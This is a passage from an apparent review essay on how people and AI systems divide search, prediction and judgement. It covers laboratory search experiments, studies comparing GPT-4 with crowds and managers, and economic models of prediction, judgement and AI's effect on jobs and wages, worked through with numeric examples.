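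However, no arm beat the naive forecast, so the best policy in this task was not to search at all. The gap between the first two arms is also too small for an investor to notice. A typical prediction missed by about 7.6 percentage points, and the two arms differed by 0.02% of that, or about 0.0015 of a percentage point.

A bigger difficulty is that no person took part after the five characteristics were chosen. The same algorithm represents the machine in one arm and the human manager in the other. A manager reading the list of surviving variables might remove one that makes no economic sense, which LASSO cannot do, or keep a favourite that LASSO would drop. The result for the machine-first arm is therefore weak evidence about machines followed by people.

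The three arms also differ in size, and their errors rise with the number of terms. Large models tend to fit chance patterns in past data, whoever chooses the variables. Comparing models with three variables each would help to separate the effect of size from that of expertise. Seven variables allow 35 sets of three, and ten of these use only the experts' five characteristics. If the other 25 sets predicted as well as those ten, the accuracy would be due to the models' small size rather than the experts' choice of variables.

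Sen and Jakkaraju acknowledge some of their work's limits. They call the experiment a proof of concept in one domain, and they admit that the novice arm only loosely matches a coin-flipping machine and that the experiment does not test the two kinds of memory. Given these limits, the results modestly support the old statistical advice to let theory narrow the candidates before fitting a model.

### How people search in the laboratory

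Psychologists and management researchers have some direct evidence on whether people resemble the simulated person. Several have used a game in which a player designs pictures for an alien with unknown tastes. Albert and Billinger (2024), in *Reproducing and Extending Experiments in Behavioral Strategy with Large Language Models*, describe a version with ten symbols that the player can switch on or off, which makes 1,024 possible pictures. The player has 24 turns, earns whatever the alien pays for each picture, and can keep selling the best one found so far. The prices come from an NK model.

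The simulation conflicts most clearly with evidence on how people respond to failure. Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher (2014), in *Search on Rugged Landscapes*, found that success kept people close to what they already had, while failure gradually led them to search further away. The finding on success loosely fits the model's recency-weighted rule. The finding on failure is the opposite of what happens in the model, where a person whose weighted average falls below 0.5 fails for ever. If anything, the participants explored too much, because they stopped making local improvements too early. People who respond to failure by searching elsewhere have less need of a machine that flips a coin to help them recover.

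Players also revise several things at once, whereas the simulated person settles each choice once, in order, and never returns to it. In several experiments, people changed an average of about 2.5 elements per move, according to Vuculescu and colleagues, who warn that seemingly harmless assumptions about search can drastically change how well a simulated solver does. In the alien game, the 69 human players whose data Albert and Billinger used changed an average of 2.36 symbols from their best picture while they were still searching. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer systems have long overtaken, changed 1.31. It searched more narrowly than the people did, which fits poorly with the common view that machines search broadly, although this is weak evidence about current models.

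People also work out how a problem is structured. In *Searching far away from the lamp-post*, Vuculescu (2017) gave people a puzzle whose parts nested inside larger parts. As they learned about its structure, they began to make what Vuculescu calls model-based moves, which were neither small local changes nor random leaps. A weighted average of past successes cannot account for such an insight. A single formula also doesn't fit everybody. In three laboratory studies with 335 people, Bergenholtz and colleagues (2023), in *Microfoundations of Adaptive Search in Complex Tasks*, found systematic differences in how long people persisted and how far they searched. Creativity, attention to detail and executive functions (the mental skills used for planning and self-control) helped to explain these differences.

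Even the assumption that the newest result counts most is doubtful in some settings. Gurney and Miller (2019) asked people to tune two dials to find the highest point of a hidden landscape, with every earlier result available on screen. Participants anchored on the first value they submitted, which the recency-weighted rule discounts most heavily and soon drops.

Sen and Jakkaraju fall back on the claim that their results hold for any searchers with these two kinds of memory. This keeps the model's calculations valid but leaves their advice to managers with little support.

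A larger experiment with the dials produced a result that no fixed rule for the person can capture. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023) had 397 people search landscapes with one peak or four. The two dials had 24 settings each, giving 576 combinations. Participants did two rounds alone and then two in which a simple program controlled the right-hand dial. The program started with large jumps, then made smaller ones and became less likely to accept worse results as the search went on.

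With the helper, people submitted about 30 settings over two rounds, compared with 43 when working alone. They made almost the same number of distant tries, between 13 and 14, so nearly all the settings they cut were fine-tuning around ones they had already tried. Their scores, adjusted for the average height of each landscape, fell slightly, from 3.72 to 3.61. Most of the fall came from participants whose task was to limit losses rather than to collect gains. These participants submitted 20 fewer settings on average, while the others submitted 6 fewer and their scores barely changed.

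Participants always played the solo rounds first, so tiredness may partly explain the drop in effort. But effort fell significantly only when the helper program arrived, not between the two solo rounds or between the two rounds with the helper. Participants also gave up one of their two dials, which could have made fine-tuning less rewarding. Gurney and colleagues suggest that some participants expected the program to do the fine-tuning for them. In Sen and Jakkaraju's model, the person follows the same formula with or without a machine, so the model cannot represent a person who stops trying because a machine is there.

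## The case for machines proposing and people choosing

There is a good argument for the usual practice of machines proposing and people choosing, which Sen and Jakkaraju challenge. A language model can write a hundred names for a café in about a minute, and the owner can recognise the best one even if they might never have thought of it.

### How breadth and judgement multiply

Suppose each candidate has a true value, which nobody knows yet, and a judged value, which the chooser assigns now. Both are on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Assume the two are jointly normal with correlation r, which means roughly that both follow bell curves and that, on average, true value rises in a straight line with judged value. Judgement is perfect when r is 1 and no better than drawing lots when r is 0.

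Among candidates that the chooser scores at J, the average true value is r × J. With r at 0.6, a candidate that looks 2 standard deviations better than average is really only about 1.2 better, because part of its high score is error in its favour. The chooser takes the candidate with the highest score. The highest of n independent standard normal draws averages about 1.54 when n is 10 and 2.51 when n is 100, so the choice has an expected true value of r times that number:

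| Candidates | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 2.92 |

Going from ten candidates to a hundred adds 0.29 if r is 0.3 and 0.58 if r is 0.6. Better judgement is also worth more when the list is longer. Breadth and judgement are therefore complements in the economic sense, which is the best theoretical reason to pair a machine that generates many candidates with a person who judges them well.

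The person and the machine aren't necessarily complements, because each can both propose and choose. Suppose the person thinks of ten ideas and judges them with an r of 0.6, for an expected value of 0.92. The machine produces a hundred and judges them with an r of 0.3, for 0.75. If the machine proposes and the person chooses, they get 1.50, which is clear synergy. But the person adds 0.75 when joining the machine and 0.92 when working alone, so the two are substitutes by a small margin. They would be complements only if the machine's r were below about 0.23. If the machine's r were 0.7, it would get 1.76 by choosing for itself, and letting the person choose instead would lower that by 0.25.

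Adding candidates is a poor substitute for better judgement. A chooser with an r of 0.6 reaches 1.50 with a hundred candidates, while one with an r of 0.3 would need about two million.

The table assumes that the chooser reads the hundredth candidate as carefully as the first. If tiredness lowers r from 0.6 to below 0.37, the person does better with ten candidates than with a hundred. This is a more convincing reason to worry about surplus machine output than the simulation's count of unused solutions, because here the surplus makes the person's choice worse.

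The candidates also have to differ from one another. Suppose half the variance in value is common to everything on the machine's list, for instance because all hundred café names are puns, which may or may not suit the place. Choosing among the names can then take advantage of only the other half. With r at 0.6, choosing from a hundred such names yields 0.83 on average, less than the 0.92 from choosing among ten independent ones.

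### How the person takes part

Proposing and choosing are separate steps in this formula, but firms can combine people and machines in other ways. Raisch and Fomina (2025), in *Combining Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the way a firm combines them determines what kind of solution it finds. Compared with ordinary human problem-solving, autonomous search, which relies most on the machine, should produce more distant solutions, meaning ones further from what the firm already does. Sequential search, in which one side's work follows the other's, should produce more local solutions. Interactive search, in which the two go back and forth, should produce more recombined solutions, meaning new mixtures of existing elements.

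These predictions are theoretical, and the reasons for them are fairly intuitive. A program that searches without human steering is not tied to the firm's habits, so it can find solutions far from them. When people and the machine work in stages, the people at one stage are likely to keep what they understand. When the two go back and forth, each can add to the other's proposals.

A machine that lists options for a person to pick from looks most like sequential search, a process that is predicted to limit the benefit of the machine's breadth. Suppose a hotel chain asks a program how to fill its rooms in winter, and the list includes a discount for long stays and a plan to rent whole floors to film crews. The manager has years of experience with discounts and none with film crews, so the manager's r is high for the first kind of proposal and low for the second. A cautious manager picks the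 discount, and the more distant proposal has no effect on the decision.

Eicke, Foege and Nüesch objected in a letter that people question a machine's proposals over several rounds rather than simply accepting or rejecting them. They said this process, which they called iterative alternative evaluation, changes both the scope and the depth of the search. A follow-up question can add candidates that were not on the first list, and it can raise r in the formula by exposing a weakness that the chooser had missed. The hotel manager might ask what film crews pay and how much damage they do, and after two or three answers the unfamiliar option is easier to judge.

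The objection seems right, and it weakens the prediction that sequential search leads to local solutions, at least where asking questions takes little effort. Raisch (2025) replied to this letter and another one in *Hybrid Problem-Solving with Large Language Models*, which discusses models such as ChatGPT and Google Gemini. People normally question such chatbots over several rounds, so sequential search becomes hard to distinguish from interactive search.

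People can also make some choices before the machine proposes anything, through the prompt they write. Pedota, Cicala and Basti, in *Human agents, generative AI, and innovation*, treat a generative model as a mixture of many "entities", such as specialists, characters and styles, any one of which may produce the answer. The prompt changes how likely each entity is to produce it. The mixture's chance of a highly creative answer is a weighted average of the entities' chances, so it cannot exceed that of the best entity for the task.

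For example, suppose that three entities produce an outstanding idea 2%, 5% and 20% of the time, and that a vague prompt selects them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The chance of an outstanding idea is then 6.5% per attempt and 49% over ten attempts. A prompt that always selects the third entity raises these chances to 20% and 89%. A person who knows which kind of expert the problem needs can therefore add a great deal without having any ideas of their own.

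Pedota and colleagues recommend that the person look for the right entity by trying a prompt, scoring the output, revising their beliefs about which entity works best, and repeating. The inequality behind this is sound, but it shows only that a best entity exists. A machine that could score the outputs well could follow the same procedure without the person.

### What the machine's proposals are worth

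In a 2023 experiment reported in *The Crowdless Future?*, Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2024) compared a machine's proposals with those of a crowd. They held a contest for business ideas in the circular economy, which aims to reuse materials instead of throwing them away, and 125 people from various industries took part. The researchers also prompted GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in two ways. In independent search, it produced each solution without reference to the others. In differentiated search, it produced them one after another, with instructions to make each one different from those before. Each of 300 outside evaluators then rated 13 of the 234 solutions.

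Business Data Solutions' *Boussioux, Lane, Zhang, Jacimovic & Lakhani — The Crowdless Future?* (2026) compares 54 solutions from a crowd with 90 from each method of prompting GPT-4. The crowd's solutions were more novel on average, and its most novel solutions were more novel than GPT-4's. GPT-4's solutions scored higher on strategic viability, financial value, environmental value and overall quality. Novelty averaged 3.51 for the crowd, 3.47 for differentiated search, in which GPT-4 was told to make its solutions different, and 3.23 for independent search. That single instruction closed most of the gap in average novelty, which suggests that much of the sameness in GPT-4's proposals came from how the researchers had asked for them.

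In the working paper from the year before, Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2023) explain the pattern with the same statistics as the formula above. A firm that needs one excellent idea needs a draw from the far right of the distribution, so it benefits from many draws and a wide spread. A language model tends to produce likely words, and training on human ratings moves its output further towards what most people accept. Members of a crowd differ in background, experience and even mood, so their ideas vary more. A comparison of the texts supported this, since the crowd's solutions differed more from one another than GPT-4's did.

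Which source is better depends on how many ideas the firm can get and read. Suppose that a crowd's ideas have an average value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, that a machine's average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and that the chooser's ratings of both correlate with their true value at 0.6. With ten ideas from each source, the machine's top-rated idea is worth slightly more on average, 0.95 against 0.92. With a hundred from each, the crowd's is worth more, 1.50 against 1.35. But a machine can easily supply a thousand ideas, which raises the value of its top-rated idea to 1.66, provided that somebody can judge a thousand ideas as well as a hundred.

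The study's evidence is more about proposing solutions than choosing among them. Nobody picked the best solution from GPT-4's list and tried it out, and the evaluators rated ideas, not businesses. In the 2024 version, the human contribution to the "human-AI" solutions was the researchers' prompts. The working paper had called the same solutions AI solutions. If the prompts contributed a lot, that supports human guidance before the search as much as human selection after it.

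*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) compared entrepreneurs' business plans with plans written by GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4. The researchers randomly chose ten applications to a European accelerator, a programme that gives young firms funding and mentoring. The accelerator had accepted five and rejected five. GPT-3.5 received each founder's description of the problem and wrote the rest of the plan, including the solution, the market and the way to reach customers. The researchers corrected spelling and grammar in the founders' versions so that good writing alone would not decide the result.

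They then recruited 250 evaluators with an average of five years' investment experience. Each evaluator saw one version of each plan without knowing who had written it. GPT-3.5's versions scored 0.14 standard deviations higher, and evaluators were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend them for the accelerator. GPT-3.5's versions scored 0.29 standard deviations higher for plans the accelerator had rejected and about the same for plans it had accepted.

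So a model that is now long out of date could match good founders and beat weaker ones, at least in written plans. But the founders had chosen every problem, and finding a problem worth solving may be harder than solving it. Ten plans are also a small sample from which to generalize about entrepreneurs, even with 2,500 ratings.

### Whether the person is the better judge

If machines can propose this well, the case for the traditional arrangement depends on the person's r. In their second study, Csaszar and colleagues used 138 plans from a start-up competition, each judged by three to five investors. They had a language model score the plans on the same criteria and averaged three runs. The model's overall scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the investors'. The two agreed most about the financials and least about how innovative the idea was.

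That figure measures agreement, not accuracy. If the investors and the model were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each would need a correlation of about 0.72 with the true value to produce the 0.52 between them. But they would also agree if both gave higher ratings to confident founders and tidy budgets, whether or not those things predict success.

The most direct evidence that people choose better came from an experiment reported in *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025). Sen also co-authored the simulation. The experiment gave two stories and one business problem to each of 199 business students and to GPT-4 in each of 60 separate runs. In one story, a doctor destroys a tumour with several weak beams of radiation from different angles, which spares the healthy tissue around it. In the other, shipwrecked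 sailors believe that dolphins push people to safety, because the sailors whom dolphins pushed out to sea never came back to report it.

Each story fits one of the two problems. In one problem, a factory can't get all its supplies by road or by rail, and should split them between several routes, as in the story about the beams. In the other, a company's voluntary training scheme went well but failed when it became compulsory. The company had heard only from the people who stayed to the end, as in the story about the sailors. The task was to solve the problem and say which story, if any, had helped.

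Without a hint, GPT-4 never named a story. After a hint that one of the stories could help, it named the right story in all 30 runs, but also named the wrong one in 29. The 92 students who received the hint named the right story 30 times and the wrong one 12 times, so 71% of their analogies were right, compared with 51% of GPT-4's. GPT-4's mistakes mostly relied on superficial similarities. In one run, it drew on the dolphins to suggest delivering the factory's goods by underwater drone. Students' mistakes more often came from stretching a cause-and-effect pattern too far.

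Puranam and colleagues conclude that machines should generate analogies and people should evaluate them. The simulation ranks a similar arrangement below one in which an expert goes first. Their own data give their conclusion only limited support. GPT-4 named both stories nearly every time, so it did not really choose between them, and a prompt that required one story would have tested its judgement better. If the students had accepted GPT-4's analogies at the rates at which they named stories themselves, they would have kept only a third of the right ones, along with an eighth of the wrong ones. People may well recognise a good analogy more often than they think of one, but the experiment did not test this because the students never saw GPT-4's suggestions.

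GPT-4 also solved the problems far more often than the students did. With the hint, all 30 of its answers used the right underlying idea, compared with 21 of the students' 92. Even without the hint, it solved the training problem in 14 of 15 runs, though it named no story. A manager who wanted a solution, rather than a correct account of which story inspired it, would have done better to ask GPT-4 alone.

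The researchers observed GPT-4's weakness at matching in the version they used in September 2024. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) cites newer work by Sen and colleagues in which language models outperformed people at picking the structurally correct analogy from competing ones, the step that the 2025 study had reserved for people.

Their own experiment had a real outcome to compare the judgements with, which the start-up competition lacked. They chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds products in advance. All the projects had started after the models' training data ended, so no model could have seen the results. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, 870 comparisons in all, and predicted which project would raise more. For the human forecasts, 346 managers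 made the same kind of comparison, and three investors with business degrees ranked all the projects.

The human forecasts had rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.45 with the money the projects raised. Several models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. It put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the strongest human forecaster. With the rank correlations as rough values of r, the best person choosing from a hundred candidates would get 1.13 and the best model 1.86. The argument for breadth still holds, but on a task like this the machine should also do the choosing.

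Adding people's judgements to those of the best model did not help either. The hybrid forecasts combined judgements made separately, so this result does not rule out a benefit from the repeated questioning that Eicke, Foege and Nüesch describe. The tool's design may affect whether such questioning helps. Csaszar and colleagues mention an experiment by Camuffo and colleagues in which the tool's design determined whether users examined an AI system's suggestions critically or passively delegated the work to it.

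Thirty projects of one kind are a small sample, and the forecasters had to predict what thousands of strangers would pay for. A manager has no special knowledge of that, whereas a model has learned from an enormous amount of text written by such strangers. The owner choosing a name for the café is in a better position than the manager, because the name's true value depends partly on whether the owner likes it. For that part, the owner's r is close to 1, and a machine can match it only by learning what the owner wants.

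## The case that people supply judgement and machines supply prediction

Economists have built a general theory on a division of labour like the one between the café owner and the language model. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) defines prediction as using known information to generate new information, especially about which situation one is in. It defines judgement as working out what each action is worth in that situation. A program might estimate a one-in-three chance that a mass in a patient's liver is malignant. To decide on a biopsy, a doctor also needs to work out how bad it would be to miss a cancer and how bad it would be to operate on a healthy patient.

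This is narrower than the everyday meaning. The managers who forecast how much Kickstarter projects would raise were making predictions in this sense, so the models' better forecasts don't count against the theory. Sen and Jakkaraju also note that economic accounts of this kind vary who does which task and hold fixed how each side adapts, while their own simulation does the reverse.

### When prediction makes judgement more valuable

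A farmer can plant the usual crop, with a payoff of 0, or a new one. The summer will be wet or dry, with equal chances. In each kind of summer the new crop's payoff is either +10 or −12, again with equal chances, and its payoff in a wet summer is independent of its payoff in a dry one. Prediction here is a weather forecast, and judgement is finding out the new crop's payoff in each kind of summer.

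Without judgement or prediction, the farmer plants the usual crop, because the new one is worth −1 on average. A perfect forecast alone doesn't change that choice, because the new crop is still worth −1 on average in either kind of summer. With judgement alone, the farmer plants the new crop only if it is worth +10 in both kinds of summer, which happens a quarter of the time and gives an average of 2.5. With both, the farmer plants it whenever it suits the coming summer, which happens half the time and gives an average of 5. Judgement is worth 2.5 without prediction and 5 with it, so the two are complements.

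Better prediction can make judgement less valuable, as in a bank's decision about a loan. The bank earns 10 if the customer repays, which has a chance of 0.7, and otherwise loses either 10 or 50, with equal chances. The loan is worth −2 on average, so a bank that knows nothing more refuses it. Learning the size of the loss is worth 2 on average, because half the time the loss turns out to be 10 and the loan becomes worth 4. But a bank with a perfect forecast of repayment lends only to customers who will repay, so learning the size of the loss is worth nothing to it.

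| | Neither | Judgement only | Prediction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Bank | 0 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

The bank knows the right action once it knows what the customer will do, but the farmer still doesn't know the right action after learning the weather. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the bank's situation with credit-card fraud. A bank that is certain a payment is fraudulent refuses it, and only when it is unsure does it have to weigh the harm of refusing a legitimate payment against the harm of accepting a fraudulent one.

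Judgement still has some value to the bank when forecasts are imperfect. Lending pays when the chance of repayment is above 50% if the loss is 10, and above 83% if the loss is 50. The size of the loss therefore affects the decision only for customers whose chance of repayment is between those two figures. As forecasts improve, fewer customers fall in that range, and the bank has less need for someone to estimate the loss.

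The 2019 model also accounts for the time judgement takes. Suppose that every payoff in the farmer's example is 12 higher, so that the usual crop earns 12 and the new one 22 or 0, and that each spell of thinking reduces the payoff by delaying the decision. With a forecast, the farmer needs to think only about the coming summer, which is worthwhile if the delay reduces the payoff by less than about 29%. Without a forecast, thinking about even one kind of summer is worthwhile only if the delay reduces the payoff by less than about 16%, and going on to the second only if each delay reduces it by less than about 3%. In that last range, faster thinking and better prediction become substitutes, because a farmer without a forecast may have to think about both kinds of summer, and faster thinking then saves time twice. Being able to judge at all is still worth more with a forecast than without one.

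One reason for the machine to go first is that the person can use its forecast to see which situations they can ignore. This reason applies whether or not the person is picking from a list.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, showed that better prediction makes some kinds of judgement more valuable and others less. In slides on the paper, Agrawal and colleagues distinguish spotting hidden opportunities from spotting hidden costs. Suppose a shop won't stock an unfamiliar product unless it has a forecast of strong demand. Without the forecast, discovering a hidden opportunity might lead the shop to stock it, but discovering a hidden cost changes nothing because the shop wasn't going to stock it anyway. With the forecast, the shop already plans to stock the product, so only a hidden cost could change the decision. Better forecasts should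 therefore raise the value of staff who are good at spotting hidden costs relative to those who are good at spotting hidden opportunities.

### More of the same, or something new

Prediction depends on data, and firms have far more data about what they already do than about new activities. In *Navigating more or less*, Levinthal (2025) separates decisions on the intensive margin (doing more or less of existing activities) from decisions on the extensive margin (starting new activities or dropping old ones). A bakery chain deciding how many staff to put on each Saturday has years of sales figures. If it is thinking of selling frozen dough to supermarkets, it has no sales figures of its own for that product, and figures from its shops may be misleading.

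On the intensive margin, Levinthal expects predictive AI to do well. It can trade off measures that people find hard to compare, such as waste in one shop against queues in another. He cites Robyn Dawes, who found in 1979 that simple linear formulas beat expert judgement at weighing several attributes at once. Conditions change here too, but often only the formula's inputs change. If a town's population falls, the chain can enter the new number into the same formula, though the formula itself may be wrong if customers start having their bread delivered.

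Levinthal concedes that machines can do much of the work on the extensive margin, where the task is to propose new things to do. Generative AI has greatly expanded the set of molecules that researchers can consider as drugs. A firm can combine a general model with its own data. People also extrapolate badly from past experience to unfamiliar futures. Even the advantage of having managers with different backgrounds is not clearly unique to people, because a firm can prompt a model to argue as a marketing manager and then as an engineer.

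His best remaining argument is that the future depends partly on what people do. The dough business needs supermarkets to give it freezer space and bakers to put effort into it. A leader who persuades them makes the venture more likely to succeed, which a forecast's accuracy alone cannot do. This is a plausible role for a person, but it is neither prediction nor judgement in the economists' sense. A leader could also play this role for a plan that a machine had picked, though perhaps with less conviction.

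### Who gains when machines join a hierarchy

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) uses a different economic model, in which people and machines differ only in how many problems they can solve, so the model doesn't rely on any special human talent. A person with knowledge of 0.4 solves 40% of the problems they meet, and each solved problem is worth 1. Someone who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person for help, which takes up part of the helper's time even if the helper doesn't know the solution.

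Before AI, less knowledgeable people become workers, who handle routine problems, and more knowledgeable people become solvers, who handle the problems workers can't. The best solvers help the best workers, who need help less often, so each solver can support a larger team.

AI then adds a large number of agents that all have the same knowledge. Autonomous agents can do whatever a person with that knowledge can do, including taking on problems alone, while assist-only agents can only answer questions. Ide and Talamàs call AI basic if it knows as much as someone who was a worker before AI arrived, and advanced if it knows as much as someone who was a solver. They assume that computing power is plentiful relative to human time, but that there are still more problems than people and machines can attempt.

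In their figures, knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, each question takes half of a solver's available time, and AI solves either 42.5% or 85% of problems. Solving the model with those values gives these incomes for the people at the two extremes:

| | Person who can solve nothing alone | Person who can solve everything |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic AI, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 |
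| Basic AI, assist-only | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advanced AI, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI, assist-only | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Basic autonomous AI moves some people from routine work into helping other workers. Before AI, everyone who could solve less than about 76% of problems was a worker. With AI, people who can solve as few as about 53% become helpers, and the best helpers leave their human teams to supervise machines. The least knowledgeable workers therefore get help from someone who can solve 53% of problems instead of 76%. Their new helper takes a slightly smaller share of what the team produces, but the difference is too small to make up for the worse help. It would be large enough if the basic AI were better, so the least knowledgeable workers lose only when the AI is below a certain level.

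Advanced autonomous AI moves people in the opposite direction. The weakest solvers, with knowledge between 0.76 and 0.85, return to routine work because machines can now give the help these solvers used to give. The least knowledgeable people gain because they get better help. With either kind of autonomous AI, the person certain to lose is the one who knows exactly as much as the machine and must now match its price.

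The top expert earns 2.00 with either autonomous machine. Each question takes half of the expert's time, so the expert can answer two, and each answer turns a machine's failure into a success worth 1. A better machine fails less often, so the expert supervises more machines.

If AI can only assist people, it can't do routine work on its own. Spare computing power then has no other use, so AI's help is free, and even a person who knows nothing can keep everything they produce with it. Experts earn less than they would with autonomous AI, because the machine takes over some of their advising and can't do routine work for them. Total output is also lower, because some computing power goes unused. Rules that keep a person in every task would therefore make incomes more equal but reduce total output.

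Call centres offer a test of the two theories. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% for novices and low-skilled workers, with little effect on experienced staff. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) argues that good and bad agents differed mainly in how well they predicted the best reply, which the AI could do for them. Ide and Talamàs would say that novices gained because the AI only assisted.

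The explanations have different implications when AI answers customers itself. Making the machine autonomous doesn't change which skill separates good agents from bad, but it puts novices in competition with the machine. Ide and Talamàs report that the payments company Klarna automated more than 700 customer service roles, and that advertisements for entry-level office jobs fell after ChatGPT appeared while those for executives rose. Many other things affect hiring, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it fits their model better than a theory based on prediction skill alone.

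Evidence that AI favours people with good judgement is thinner. Agrawal and colleagues' main example was a study of scientists by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, which MIT publicly disowned in May 2025, shortly before their article's issue date. A better example is an experiment by Roldán-Monés, who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debate competition. The tool helped weaker debaters to argue more clearly, and stronger ones to be more credible and better at refuting opponents. One can read clarity as execution, and credibility and refutation as judgement, though the experiment did not measure judgement separately.

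### When machines also judge

The 2019 model assumed that only people can judge, on the grounds that an AI had no way to work out preferences in people's heads. Agrawal still held much the same view in an August 2025 interview, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025), arguing that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs.

But the 2019 chapter also explains how firms can move judgement into machines. A self-driving car works because someone has already decided what it should do when a child runs into the road. Firms can make such decisions in advance for common situations, where they know the best action, and for situations that nobody can predict, where the machine only needs to follow a safe default. People still handle the situations in between, which a machine can recognise but for which nobody has settled the right response. Each time people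 decide how to respond to one, they create an example that a firm can study and program.

In the farmer's example, person and machine become substitutes once the machine's judgement is more than about 77% accurate. Suppose the machine forecasts the summer perfectly and also guesses, with 80% accuracy, whether the new crop will be worth +10 or −12. Acting on its guesses earns 2.8 on average, so a person with perfect judgement adds 2.2, compared with 5 if the machine only forecast the summer. The 2.2 is less than the 2.5 the person would earn without the machine, so the two are substitutes. At 95% accuracy, the person adds only 0.55.

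So the theory's conclusion depends on how well a machine can estimate what outcomes are worth to people. Part of this task is ordinary analysis, such as estimating what a default would cost the bank, and there is no obvious reason a machine can't do it. Another part is deciding what to care about, such as how many honest customers the bank is willing to turn away to avoid one bad loan. The bank's owners have to make that decision, or at least it has to reflect what they want. But they might make it in an afternoon and apply it to a million loans, so they would remain in charge but have little work to do.

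Agrawal and colleagues have since revised their account in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), which separates opportunity judgement from payoff judgement. Opportunity judgement means noticing that something could be improved, and it always complements a tool. Payoff judgement means, much as before, knowing which action to take in a given situation. It complements a tool only if the tool doesn't lead people to cut their effort so much that they succeed less often.

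A person keeps improving a piece of work until they fail to spot another improvement. Someone with a 50% chance of spotting the next improvement makes one improvement on average, and someone with an 80% chance makes four. If a tool raises the net benefit of each improvement from 1 to 1.5, the first person gains 0.5 and the second gains 2.

That result depends on the tool not spotting improvements itself. If it gave everyone an 80% chance of spotting them, both people would end up with 6, and a talent for noticing what needs work would make no difference. According to the paper, generative AI supplies some of both kinds of judgement, so "always" holds for drawing software but not necessarily for a model that can criticise the drawing.

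Two months later the same economists modelled a machine that needs no human partner. In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, routine workers extend existing knowledge to nearby questions, and geniuses work out new answers at a cost that rises with the square of the distance from what people already know. Suppose a routine worker's answer loses value in a straight line and is worthless at a distance of 0.4, while distance costs an AI genius twice as much as a human one:

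| Distance from existing knowledge | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The AI beats the routine workers at every distance except zero, where they tie, and in the long run it replaces them entirely. Human geniuses are scarce, so they move to the most distant questions, where their lead is largest. However, the model assumes that lead. If distance reduced the AI's performance no more than it reduces people's, human geniuses would have no advantage anywhere. The economists also concede that they left out collaboration, which may be the source of most of the value.

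In the short run, the order of losses could be different. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes a period in which firms have not yet reorganised and can use genius-level AI on only a small set of frontier problems. During that period, the AI would mostly replace human geniuses rather than routine workers. The effect on each group depends on how many problems are ready for a machine to attempt.

In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) centres his reply to *Genius on Demand* on that supply of problems. Using the model of Ide and Talamàs, he argues that intelligent machines make people redundant only if the machines can work without them, computing power exceeds the supply of problems, and it costs too much to turn people's needs into new tasks that a machine can attempt. Under those conditions, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. If the machines still need a person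 for each task, everyone keeps a job and wages move closer together.

For example, suppose an AI solves 90% of the tasks it attempts, each solved task is worth 1, and specifying and checking a task costs 0.6. Firms profit by creating more tasks until computing power is scarce enough to cost 0.3 per task. People whose work saves some of that computing power still earn a wage. If specifying and checking cost 0.9 or more, firms would stop creating tasks and machines would take over the existing ones.

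Garicano uses radiology as his example. In September 2025 he reported that demand and pay for radiologists were at record highs, even though the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and a program had beaten radiologists on some benchmarks by 2017. He attributes this to the variety of real cases and to liability, which keep a person involved in every diagnosis. The variety of cases protects radiologists only until machines can handle it. Liability could protect them for longer, even if machines both predict and judge better, but a change in the law could end that protection abruptly.

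## When a simple heuristic beats a fuller calculation

The economists base their division of labour on the assumption that machines predict better than people. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that a heuristic that ignores some of the information can predict more accurately than a calculation that uses all of it, even if gathering and processing the information took no time or effort. If they are right, human heuristics can be an asset to a partnership with a machine, as well as a limitation the machine can make up for.

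Under the theory of ecological rationality, no heuristic is good or bad in itself, because its accuracy depends on how well it fits the environment. For example, a baseball fielder can catch a ball that is already high in the air by running so that the angle of gaze stays constant, without estimating speed, wind or spin. The same rule fails if the ball has only just left the bat.

### Take-the-best, step by step

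Take-the-best is a heuristic for judging which of two things scores higher on some unknown quantity. It relies on cues, which are yes-or-no facts that point towards a higher or lower score. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, apply it to homelessness in American cities, using data from the 1980s. In this extract, a 1 points to more homelessness:

| Cue, most valid first | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
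|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Few vacant homes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
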